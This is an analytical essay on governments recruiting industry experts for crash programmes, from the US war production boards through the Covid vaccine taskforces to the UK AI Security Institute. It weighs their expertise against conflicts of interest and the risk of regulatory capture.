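# Relying on the regulated industry for expertise in crash state programmes

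## Who is borrowed from industry, and on what terms

A crash programme is a state effort to reach a technical goal far faster than normal procedures allow. For example, developing a vaccine and getting it to the public typically takes at least ten years, but in 2020 the British government set out to do it in 12 to 18 months, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). Such a programme needs to find people within weeks who understand the technology and the companies that make it. Most of these people already work for those companies, so governments have borrowed executives, scientists and engineers from firms whose goods they were about to buy, whose factories they were about to direct, or whose products they were about to test.

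Officials nearly eighty years apart have given much the same reason for borrowing people from industry. Donald Nelson, who ran the American War Production Board, told a Senate committee in January 1942 that he must have businessmen on nominal pay because they had essential knowledge of business, according to the caption of a press photograph in the Truman Library (1942). The National Audit Office found that the British government created its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it feared that the civil service lacked some of the knowledge needed to secure vaccines quickly.

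### Three cases

The American war boards are the earliest example. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, merchants, manufacturers and bankers joined the government for a token dollar a year plus expenses, as the reference entry *Dollar-a-Year Man* recounts. In the strict sense, a dollar-a-year executive works for the government for a nominal sum while the company goes on paying the salary. Many of the 1917 recruits served on the War Industries Board, which steered materials and factories towards military needs. President Roosevelt brought in executives again from 1940, first through a defence advisory commission, then through the Office of Production Management in January 1941 and the War Production Board a year later. Time magazine listed some of the commission's early recruits. Edward Stettinius had left a $100,000 post as board chairman of United States Steel to run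 the commission's raw materials section, and his staff included the heads of a bearings company and an industrial alcohol company and a vice president of the New York Central railway.

The second case is a pair of Covid vaccine programmes. Britain's Vaccine Taskforce had to find and buy vaccines for the country, arrange for some to go abroad, and build up manufacturing at home. By December 2020 it had the equivalent of 201.7 full-time staff, of whom 79.9 came from outside the civil service. It found these outsiders partly by asking industry advisers for introductions and partly through consultancies, whose staff it took on secondment or for short placements. A secondee's employer lends them to the government and expects them back. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist in the life sciences, chaired the taskforce unpaid from May 2020 to the end of that year. The American programme, Operation Warp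 Speed, began in May 2020. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, was a former head of the drug company GSK's vaccines business and worked as a contractor, paid one dollar.

The third case, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), is still running. The government announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests advanced AI models, before and after release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, drawn from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, and funding of £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, was its chief technology officer until she became vice-chair in the autumn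 of 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors have come from elsewhere. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and his successor, Henry de Zoete, was a government adviser who had founded a technology start-up (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time, inside the Commerce Department. Its first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led a research team at OpenAI. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

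### Four ties to a firm

The term "industry recruits" covers secondees, contractors, unpaid advisers and former employees. They differ in what still connects them to a company.

The most direct connection is a salary that the company still pays. Time wrote in 1942 of men "taking the Government's symbolic dollar but still drawing industry's thousands". Canada had the same system in the same war. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Dollar-a-Year Man* explains that the companies paid the salaries and Ottawa paid the living expenses. The state gets senior people it could not otherwise afford, but the company can stop their income. That is a conflict of interest, meaning a private interest that could influence, or appear to influence, a public decision, whether or not it does. Having one is not an offence. In the British taskforce, 38 people had registered at least one conflict by December 2020. That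 figure counts the people exposed to temptation or suspicion and does not show how many gave in to temptation.

A recruit can hold shares in a firm without ever having worked for it, and their value may move with the decision the recruit is helping to make. Shares are also the easiest tie to cut, through divestment, which means selling a holding that would create a conflict. Bernard Baruch, the financier who later led the War Industries Board, sold most of his shares before he took up his first defence post in 1916 and put almost three-quarters of a $10 million fortune into government bonds, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of the AI company Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for perhaps $900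 billion, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A recruit who keeps a holding can instead use recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect their own interests.

Expecting to return to the firm is harder to deal with, because there is nothing to sell. The Truman Committee, the Senate inquiry into war production before which Nelson appeared, wrote of companies "loaning the services" of dollar-a-year men. The quotation comes from Glotzer (1942), a Trotskyist attack on the system, but the words are the committee's. They imply that the men would go back to their companies. Someone who will be back next year has reason to wonder how colleagues there would take a decision, even if nobody at the company gets in touch. Some AISI staff call their time in government a "tour of duty", according to The Star, which suggests an end date but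 not a particular next employer. If they feel any pull, it comes from all the employers they might join.

A recruit's only tie to industry may be a past job. Sir Richard Sykes, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce after Bingham, recalled in the UK Vaccine Taskforce's report on its first year that he had been chief executive of GlaxoWellcome in 1998. That company later merged into GSK, and by the end of 2020 the taskforce had provisionally agreed to buy GSK's joint vaccine with Sanofi. If a former executive keeps no shares or pension in the old firm, only acquaintances and habits of mind remain after twenty years. Those may still matter, and they may favour the industry's way of seeing things more than any one company. But no rule can remove this tie without also excluding the expertise the state wanted, because the recruit gained it in the past job.

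The movement of people between an industry and the public bodies that deal with it is often called the revolving door. The phrase covers both past employment in the industry and an expected return to it, so it is worth asking in each case which is meant.

| Recruit | Salary from the firm | Shares | Expected return | Past employment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar-a-year executive | Yes | Possible | Usually | No |
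| Vaccine secondee | Depends on the loan agreement | Possible | Yes, by definition | No |
| Unpaid taskforce chair (Bingham) | None from a vaccine supplier | Indirect, through her investment firm's funds | Yes, to the investment firm | No |
| $1 contractor (Slaoui) | No | Yes: kept those in GSK, sold those in Moderna | None agreed | No, because of the shares |
| Former AI company researcher | No | Only if equity from the old job is unsold | None agreed, though many could go back | Yes, once any equity is gone |

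Government pay is a poor guide to a recruit's ties to industry. The government paid a steel executive in 1942 and Slaoui in 2020 a dollar each, but the executive had an employer to answer to and Slaoui had a shareholding. Not everyone known as a dollar-a-year man fit the strict definition. Time reported that Stettinius had given up his job at United States Steel. No manufacturer was paying Baruch, and he paid for his first committee's offices himself. A charge that is true of executives still on a company payroll may not be true of either man.

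AI companies pay their staff largely in equity, so a researcher who has resigned may still own part of the former employer, and the "past employment only" entry in the AI researcher's row needs checking. AISI also pays far less than the companies do. Its staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and The Star reported that many of them gave up packages worth millions.

### Three jobs the state may give them

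How much a recruit's tie to industry matters depends on whether the job is to direct firms, buy from them or judge what they make.

Directing means telling companies what to produce and whom to supply. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of an official American history of the war, describes how the priority power worked. An official could tell a copper producer which customers to supply and how much to deliver to each. A maker of electric motors might have to send part of its output to a builder of Navy planes and another part to a refrigerator factory serving crowded war-production towns. The government could also forbid the use of a plant for inessential goods. These orders bind the firm, so the industry can fairly be called regulated, but their purpose is to increase its output. The state and the companies agree that production should rise, but they can disagree sharply about who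 gets the copper, and a recruit from a company that uses copper comes from one of the firms competing for it.

Buying is different because the seller can refuse. When the British government asked companies for data during its checks on candidate vaccines, a minority of requests went unanswered, and the taskforce could not compel a reply. It could offer money, and both sides wanted a working vaccine soon, but their interests differed on price and risk. By 8 December 2020 the government had signed five contracts with an expected cost of £2.9 billion, and had agreed to pay £914 million of it before any regulator had approved the product. Only one contract promised a full refund of the upfront payment if the vaccine failed. Many companies asked for protection against every legal claim. Ministers granted narrower cover, but in four of the five contracts they set no limit on what the state might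 have to pay, the National Audit Office found. A buyer's adviser with a tie to the seller could do harm when terms like these are being set.

Ministers, rather than the taskforce's recruits, took the decisions on all supply contracts, and civil servants handled day-to-day procurement, according to the UK government's *VTF objectives and membership of the steering group*. A separate body, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, decided whether a vaccine was safe, and it approved the first one on 2 December 2020. Drug companies are a regulated industry, but the agency regulates them, while the taskforce bought from them. Of the three jobs, buying is therefore the one that the phrase "regulated industry" fits least.

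The war boards did not separate directing from buying in this way. In the First World War the War Industries Board supervised the purchase of military supplies and organised the industries that made them. Baruch recruited its staff from businesses that the board regulated and won compliance mainly with lucrative contracts, according to a Macmillan history textbook. He could cut off an unco-operative manufacturer's materials, but he had to negotiate with large industries such as steel and motor vehicles, according to 1914-1918-online. Commodity sections, one for each major industry, did much of the work, and the historian Paul Koistinen (2015) describes a system run by businessmen who served for a dollar a year or for nothing. In the second war the Army and Navy did most of their own purchasing, but the War Production Board decided how materials were shared out and could limit how much the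 purchasing departments bought. An executive on such a board could influence both the size of an order and a competitor's chance of filling it, so it is difficult to treat the boards' record as evidence about buying alone.

The interests of the state and the firm differ most when the state is judging the firm's product. A tester succeeds by finding faults that the developer missed or would have preferred to fix quietly, and a bad result can delay a launch. The term "regulated industry" fits this work most naturally, and this is also where people most fear regulatory capture, in which a public body's decisions come to serve the industry it oversees. The Star reported that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

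Yet the AI institutes have less legal power than regulators usually do. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. Its American counterpart has also relied on voluntary co-operation. This is a form of dependence, which means a state's inability to do a task without people, information or access that the firms can withhold. AISI says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, while The Star reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. On either account, the companies decide how much AISI sees. AISI cannot keep a model off the market until the company supplies the data, as a drug regulator can with a drug.

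## The case for recruiting from the industry

Most of the people who have argued for recruiting from industry had first-hand experience of it. Donald Nelson needed dollar-a-year executives to staff the War Production Board. Kate Bingham was herself a recruit to the Vaccine Taskforce, and Geoffrey Irving went to AISI after working at two AI companies. None of them set out the whole case, but their reasons fit together into an argument with five premises:

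1. The knowledge that a crash programme needs is practical and recent, and little of it is in writing.
2. The people who have this knowledge work for the companies.
3. Training anyone else would take longer than the emergency allows.
4. Recruits bring contacts and credibility, which make companies co-operate.
5. Delay costs the public more than the recruits' bias does.

If all five arguments hold, the state should recruit from the industry and tolerate the conflicts of interest. Some are much stronger than others, and their strength varies with the programme.

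### What officials did not know

Bingham (2024) writes in *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* that the officials who first made up the taskforce had little expertise in the drug industry, knew little about recent advances in vaccines and had no close relationships with the companies. They had handed the survey of the world's vaccine candidates to a management consultancy, which had no specialist knowledge of vaccines either. Bingham took the job back and gave it to her deputy, Clive Dix, a former biotechnology chief executive, and a team he recruited from industry. Dix's team narrowed about 190 candidates to seven by asking whether each was likely to be safe, whether it would work well enough to win approval, and whether anyone could make it quickly in huge quantities.

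In oral evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Kate Bingham said that the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, had to stop officials from investing in a plant that would make vaccines in chicken eggs, the traditional method. Vallance asked them whether they had heard of recombinant techniques, which use engineered genes instead. This is weak evidence for hiring executives, because a university biologist could also have corrected the officials. Vallance was a government employee at the time, though he had previously led research at GSK. In her *2021 Kate Bingham Romanes Lecture*, Bingham called his background "sheer good luck" for the government.

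Manufacturing is a better example of knowledge that people pick up on the job. In April 2020 the plan was to have 30 million doses of the Oxford vaccine by September. That projection was based on small laboratory batches, and by June it was clear that full-scale production would yield far less. The American company Moderna was reluctant to answer the taskforce's detailed questions about the Swiss factory that would supply Britain. Dix concluded that Britain would get no meaningful supply from Moderna before mid-2021 at best, and Bingham wrote that events proved him right. She was praising her own team, so her account calls for some caution, although the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement* also praised the taskforce's work.

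In 1942 the American government wanted simpler specifications for military goods so that factories could make them more easily. According to ibiblio's *Defensive War*, part of a history of the wartime administration, civilian manufacturing experts inside the military's purchasing offices did the most effective work on this.

### Where the knowledge is

Some of the expertise behind the vaccine programme came from outside industry. University scientists designed the Oxford vaccine. Only four of the eleven members of the taskforce's steering group came from the life sciences industry, its investors or its trade association. The others included a deputy chief medical officer, a former diplomat and an official from the National Institute for Health Research who knew how to recruit volunteers for trials. Bingham was scathing about Whitehall's lack of scientific skills, but she agreed at the inquiry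 that the civil servants on her team had handled contracts, project management and diplomacy very well.

The war boards needed some knowledge that no single industry had. In the first six months of 1942 the Army, the Navy and the other purchasing agencies placed more than $100 billion of contracts, more than the American economy had ever produced in a year. Locomotive works switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more. In March the War Production Board's Planning Committee, under the economist Robert Nathan, and its research and statistics bureau began the effort to bring the programme back within what the economy could produce. An executive who knew one industry thoroughly was not well placed to see that the orders added up to too much. Businessmen on the board complained of "impractical planners", according to ibiblio.

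The claim that the companies hold the knowledge is strongest for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Training such a model takes more computing power than a university can normally afford, so few people outside a handful of companies have done it, and the companies keep many of their methods secret. A former employee may be bound to keep those secrets, but will still know which questions to ask. But AISI also needs other kinds of expert. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it needs people who understand these weapons, and they are more likely to work in a government laboratory than at an AI company.

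Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he moved mainly because government had too few people like him. He had worked on AI for ten years before he joined the institute in April 2024. He worried that safety research was too slow compared with progress in AI. He believed that most people at the companies meant well but faced "constant pressure to prioritise speed over caution", and that governments could help them co-ordinate on safer choices. Few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so he expected to achieve more there than on a company's safety team, and all but one of the people he consulted agreed.

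While deciding whether to join AISI, Irving asked what he would work on there if others were already testing models. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list on the whiteboard. A new institute without anyone of his background would have had trouble writing that list, which is a good argument for hiring him. It also means that a recruit from industry helped decide what the institute would study.

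Irving's account supports the other premises less. He did not claim to have unwritten knowledge, or contacts who would get his former employers to co-operate. He left partly because he was uneasy that safety research inside a company also speeds up AI progress. Someone who leaves for that reason may not be typical of the company's staff, and any bias may be against the old employer.

### How long the emergency lasts

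In the spring of 2020 there was no time to train experts in vaccine manufacturing. A doctorate takes years, and Bingham had a strategy and a team within six weeks of her appointment. In 1942 Nelson similarly kept most of the staff he had inherited, and much of the existing organisation, because he feared that replacing them would cause delays.

The argument that there is no time to train people gets weaker as a programme gets older. The United States had been building its war agencies since May 1940, about a year and a half before Pearl Harbor. AISI is three years old, long enough to have trained some of its own specialists. A government that still makes this argument after several years has probably not tried very hard to train people.

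Bingham made much the same complaint about consultants, telling the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a civil service which keeps outsourcing such work never builds the expertise itself. The same can happen with industry recruits, who take their knowledge with them when they leave. She wanted government to keep a permanent team for pandemic threats, to aim for half its graduate recruits to come from science and technology subjects, and to make mid-level officials work in industry for a time before promotion. On her account, then, government brought in outsiders at short notice to make up for its failure to prepare.

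### What contacts can and cannot do

Bingham wrote that the taskforce needed "trusted, current relationships" with drug and biotechnology companies. She used one such relationship in May 2020 to approach BioNTech, the German company developing a vaccine with Pfizer. Her first contact there was Sean Marett, a senior executive she had backed at an earlier company. Her investment firm had also sold companies to Pfizer, and Pfizer had invested in one of the firm's funds. Dix's team found both companies accessible and candid. In July Britain became the first country to sign outline terms for their vaccine, for 40 million doses.

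Personal contacts were only part of the reason. Britain planned to vaccinate about 30 million people, which made it a small customer, so the taskforce offered companies help that only a state could give. The health service could run large trials, the government set up a national register of volunteers, and the medicines regulator agreed to review data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. Britain also committed more than $800 million to the Pfizer vaccine. Just before the two sides signed the outline terms, the companies warned that the Trump administration was planning to requisition all the available doses, and that Britain could secure its place only by agreeing binding terms on legal liability within 24 hours. The taskforce's director general and its chief negotiator, who had both come from government posts, met the deadline. Someone the companies didn't know might have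 reached the same deal with the same money and authority, though perhaps they would have waited longer for a reply to the first call.

The taskforce was not lenient with Moderna, although critics of industry recruitment worry that this kind of goodwill may make people lenient. Moncef Slaoui, the American programme's chief adviser and a former Moderna director, told Bingham he was convinced that the company could scale up production, but he was less sure when it could deliver outside the United States. She and her colleagues still declined to commit several hundred million dollars in the summer of 2020, and signed non-binding terms for seven million doses instead.

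But Bingham took the companies' side in several disputes after she left. The government cancelled its order from Valneva, a French company with a plant in Scotland, and demanded that the American company Novavax return $112.5 million paid in advance for vaccines the government no longer wanted. Bingham called both actions improper, partly on public-interest grounds, because companies that think the state has treated them badly may be slower to help in the next pandemic. The regulator eventually approved both vaccines. Still, a taxpayer might want the government's adviser to ask first whether the country needed the doses. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an adviser who defends suppliers is protecting a useful relationship or has come to share their point of view.

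### When speed is worth some bias

"In an emergency delay can be literally life-threatening," Bingham wrote. The taskforce therefore did not base its choice of vaccines on price, and it recommended paying for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Bingham told the inquiry that waiting for the trial results before investing in manufacturing would have added another year.

The government's own figures give a rough idea of how much bias would be worth accepting in such a programme in return for speed. In June 2020 the taskforce expected to spend about £5 billion by the end of 2022. Officials put the benefit to the economy at between £10 billion and £200 billion. If the lowest figure was right and the benefit would have arrived evenly over a year, a month's delay would have cost about £830 million, or a sixth of the budget. Recruits who saved a month could have let suppliers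 overcharge by that amount and the country would have been no worse off. Bingham considered the estimates speculative, and this calculation leaves out both the lives that a month would save and the unlimited legal liabilities that the state took on.

The benefits of recruiting from the industry outweigh the risk of bias only because the worst likely result was wasted public money. Even if a recruit favoured a supplier, the medicines regulator would still examine the product before anyone received it.

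Nelson also thought the risk depended on the job. He could have taken over military purchasing in 1942, as many people urged, but he refused, partly because he thought the change would slow production. He also told the Truman Committee that he could not have recruited the right people to award contracts without exposing them to heavy criticism, according to ibiblio. So the Army and Navy went on signing the contracts, but his businessmen helped decide who got the steel and copper, and could still be tempted to favour some firms over others.

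Speed is a poor reason to accept bias in a body that judges products. A buyer who favours a supplier may pay too much and still get a working vaccine, but a tester who favours a developer may tell ministers that a dangerous model is safe. That could be worse than no test at all, because without one ministers might have stayed cautious. Delay is a problem here too, since companies go on releasing models while an institute trains its staff. This is a good reason to hire people who can start testing at once, but not to accept lenient tests.

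### Knowing the industry and being paid by it

The five premises concern what recruits know, whom they know and how soon they can start. They support hiring people who know the industry, but not hiring people it still pays, because an executive knows just as much after resigning. Nelson defended both. Time reported that he considered dollar-a-year men essential even though companies still paid them, and according to the Truman Library, he complained that the Truman Committee was frightening businessmen he badly needed.

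The wartime reply was that executives would not, or could not, live on government pay. Unwillingness was a poor excuse when the country was drafting young men into the army, but the claim that they could not deserves more sympathy, at least for a middle-ranking production manager with a mortgage and children. Few managers could have afforded to give up their jobs, as Edward Stettinius had done at United States Steel.

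Even then, the reply shows only that somebody had to pay these men more than the normal government rate. The government could have done so itself, with a special pay scale for scarce specialists. Setting one up takes time and approval, while the companies were already paying these men, and this is probably the best practical argument for the dollar-a-year system. But the delay would justify a few months on a company's payroll more easily than several years. And some specialists will accept a large pay cut, as AISI's recruits have done.

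The state can also pay the expert's employer. Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that he joined the taskforce on secondment from his company, C4X Discovery, which invoiced for three days a week although he worked full time. He was still employed in the industry, but Bingham said that, as far as she knew, nobody on the taskforce was involved with any company making a Covid vaccine.

A serving employee has one advantage over someone who has resigned, which is access to colleagues and current company information. That matters most when the task concerns one company's own product. Pfizer's vaccine had to stay extremely cold on its way to patients, and Pfizer placed some of its own people in the taskforce's team, which worked with the company on distribution. They were useful because they still worked for Pfizer, and they could plan deliveries without advising the government on what to pay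 for the vaccine.

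## The case against: how recruits can bend a programme

Critics of industry recruitment worry about people who help decide something their company cares about, such as a price, a share of the copper supply or the wording of a test result. Pfizer's staff, by contrast, could plan deliveries that had to stay cold from inside the government's team without harming anyone. The critics describe four ways a programme can go wrong. A recruit may have money at stake now (present interest) or may hope for a job later (future interest). A recruit with neither interest may still see problems as the industry does (shared outlook). The state may also be unable to check what companies tell it (control of information).

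### Money at stake now

A recruit who draws a company's salary or owns its shares may take part in a decision that will affect its profits. On a war board, for example, a refrigerator executive might help decide who gets scarce electric motors. When several options are defensible, the recruit can argue for the one that suits the company, and the others may not object, because the option is reasonable and the recruit knows the subject best.

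The Truman Committee raised this objection in 1942 against men who were still on company payrolls. In 2020, a lobbyist for the American consumer group Public Citizen said in *Vaccine Czar Should Be Subject to Conflict of Interest Code* that Moncef Slaoui "personally stands to make a fortune from determining winners and losers". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, raises the same concern, noting that many AI experts own equity in those companies. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for anyone who moves between an auditor and a company it audits.

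Bias of this kind should favour one company over its rivals and be absent from decisions the recruit took no part in. An investigator could look for both signs using meeting minutes and a list of shareholdings.

Defenders usually reply that divestment or recusal can deal with a recruit's current interests. They also point out that recruits seldom decide alone. Ministers decided on Britain's vaccine contracts, so a biased adviser would have had to persuade people with no stake in the outcome. That is reassuring only if the ministers could tell good advice from bad, and the government had brought in advisers because it doubted that its own staff could.

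### A job later

The prospect of a future job can bias recruits even if no company has made them an offer or spoken to them. People on short government contracts know roughly which companies might employ them next. They want those companies to think them reasonable, so they settle doubtful points in the companies' favour. For example, a tester might find a week before a model's release that it gives partial help with a cyberattack. Rating the flaw serious rather than moderate would probably delay the launch.

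In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe a possible case of capture. The American telecommunications regulator made a series of decisions that pleased the industry. Just over a year later, in 2011, a commissioner whose vote had been pivotal left to become a vice-president at Comcast, a company the agency regulated. Carpenter and Moss find capture plausible here, but they don't think the sequence of events proves it. The commissioner may have voted out of conviction, and Comcast may have wanted someone who held those views.

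Better evidence would come from comparing officials who later joined a company with colleagues who stayed or left for a university. If the prospect of a company job influenced decisions, the first group should have been more lenient in similar cases, and increasingly so as they neared departure. A list of who went where cannot settle this, but an investigator can use one to choose whose decisions to examine. The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog, publishes one such list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026).

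Hoping for a job in industry could also make officials stricter. AI companies need people who can find flaws, so a tester who has found a flaw the developer missed is a more attractive hire than one who approved everything. Several studies of other industries have tried to measure which effect is larger.

### Stigler's theory

Present and future interest are both forms of self-interest, which is also the basis of the best-known theory of how industries influence government. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which the state designs and runs mainly for the industry's benefit. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return, the industry gives political parties votes and resources such as campaign contributions.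 The public seldom resists, because few voters find it worthwhile to study a rule that costs each of them a little.

One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted strict limits because lorries were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of only 7,000 pounds on a lorry that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds on one that served a single station. Across the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more lorries, where railway journeys were longer (and lorries less of a threat), and where roads were better. These factors together accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled lorries and a quarter for six-wheeled ones. But a government that cared only about its road surfaces would also have allowed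 heavier lorries on better roads, so the link with road quality need not reflect industry influence.

Stigler wrote mostly about parties and legislators, but his reasoning also applies to recruits with a salary, shares or a future job at stake. He thought it pointless to preach to the commissioners who regulated railways and road haulage. To change how they behaved, reformers had to change the commissioners' political support and stop rewarding them for services to the carriers. For a war board, this is an argument for taking executives off company payrolls.

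The theory leaves out the other two mechanisms. It does not cover officials who favour the industry out of honest conviction. It considers ignorance among voters, but not officials misled by companies. ProMarket, the magazine of a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, ran a largely admiring retrospective that still listed overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article.

The industries Stigler described also mostly wanted rules that would keep rivals out. Moss and Carpenter think companies now more often press for weaker rules or none (*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*). The AI policy specialists interviewed in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, mostly feared the same thing. A biased AI tester is therefore more likely to do harm by passing a dangerous model than by failing a competitor's safe one.

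### Seeing problems as the industry does

American bank regulators spent much of the two decades before the 2008 financial crisis relaxing rules in ways that suited the banks. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) doubted that corruption was the reason, because many of the regulators seemed to believe that freer markets would help the public. He argued instead for what he called cultural capture. When experts disagree on a technical question and officials cannot settle it on the evidence, the officials lean towards people they trust. These tend to be people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know and will have to meet again. The officials then adopt the industry's view of the public interest and act on it in good faith.

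Kwak drew on experiments in psychology and economics. In one, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than other officers, although the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels had almost nothing to do with the scores. These results come from small games and may not carry over to a government office. Kwak added an anecdote about financial bloggers whom the US Treasury invited to meet its officials in 2009. The Treasury offered them no material benefit except cookies, but one of them, Steve Randy Waldman, left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

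Kwak wrote about officials who adopt an industry's outlook through dealing with it. An industry recruit may arrive with that outlook after twenty years in the business. Suppose a drug company asks the state to cover every legal claim that might arise from a new vaccine. A recruit who has handled many such requests may think this one normal and the risk remote, while a lawyer who has represented injured patients would probably fight it. Both could be advising honestly, and the state's liability could depend on which one it hired.

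In AI, the decision might be what to test, as with Geoffrey Irving's whiteboard list for AISI. Someone with his background is well placed to think of dangers that a better test or training method could reduce. An outsider to the industry might have asked first whether companies should be building the systems being tested at all.

The recruit could sell every share, resign from the company and promise never to go back, and would still give the same advice, because they believe it. Kwak thought this made cultural capture harder to remedy than corruption. A corrupt official will change sides for a better offer, but people who have absorbed an idea along with their professional identity may not know where it came from.

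Shared outlook is also the hardest of the four mechanisms to detect. It should favour the whole industry, so a search for special treatment of the recruit's old company would miss it. A government could give the same file to recruits from several companies and to equally qualified people from outside the industry, and see whether the recruits' answers cluster. It could also look at who gets meetings. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, who headed the American derivatives regulator, guessed that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings. But a record of meetings reveals little about their effect. Kwak conceded in a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that he could not isolate the effect because any regulatory decision has too many possible causes.

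The industry may also be right. Structural engineers agree about bridges because they understand them, and an outsider who disagrees is usually mistaken. Excluding industry people would not free an agency from influence either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that many other special interests could try to sway an AI regulator.

Defenders of the AI institutes reply more specifically that some of the companies' sharpest critics used to work for them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes how a group of senior researchers left OpenAI together around the end of 2020 because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Their departure is good evidence that people who leave a company need not stay loyal to it, but weaker evidence that they don't share its outlook, because the group went on to found Anthropic, which builds the same kind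 of product.

Defenders can draw a better argument from Kwak's own theory. He contrasted bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who tend to join because they want to protect the environment and expect themselves to act accordingly. If people join an AI institute because the technology worries them, as Irving did, their view of the job's purpose may lead them to resist the companies' influence.

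### What companies tell the state

A company can bend a programme by giving officials too little information, even if they are honest and have no ties to it. Suppose a war board asks a copper producer how much more it could mine, and the company replies that expansion is impossible. The board has no engineers of its own to check, so it rations copper on that basis. A company can also supply too much information. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who described how American companies exploit agencies' duty to consider every submission by overwhelming the agencies with complicated material.

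Recruits did not create this problem, and a good one can reduce it, as Clive Dix's team did with Moderna. But when recruits leave, the state loses their ability to check companies' claims, and a recruit's call to a former colleague is not a real check on what a company says.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, where companies know much more than their regulators and where a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AISI's access to models depends on the companies' co-operation. When the government renamed the institute, Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research group critical of the industry, said that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". Khlaaf was objecting to partnerships rather than to hiring company staff.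 But an institute that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism of that company's models, whoever does the testing.

An auditor can look for bias towards the company by tracing each important figure in a decision back to its source and asking whether anyone outside the company checked it. When better figures become available, the auditor can also check whether the errors mostly favoured the company, since random errors would go in both directions.

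The main reply comes from the political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose argument Moss and Carpenter summarise. He argues that when a subject is complicated, a regulator may have to rely on the industry for information, and the industry can use this to its advantage. The result may look like favouritism but still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Moss and Carpenter add that some regulators avoid this problem, and give American drug regulation as an example.

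### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They reserve the word for regulation that repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore set out an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted in ways that could plausibly have caused much of the shift. Evidence of contact between regulators and industry falls well short of this. Carpenter and Moss compare it to neighbours hearing a murder victim argue with his son a few days before the death, which is good reason to question the son but not enough to convict him.

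Critics have sometimes been wrong to blame industry pressure for a regulator's decision. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and a colleague checked the records and found no sign of improper pressure. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the decision, which kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

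Recent work on AI does not meet this standard. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. Ten were cases of the revolving door, four of which involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office. But they counted a move between government and industry whether or not it had changed a decision, and a quarter of the articles came from a collection that researchers had gathered on the subject. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 did not think industry had captured American AI policy,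 although many were uneasy about its influence.

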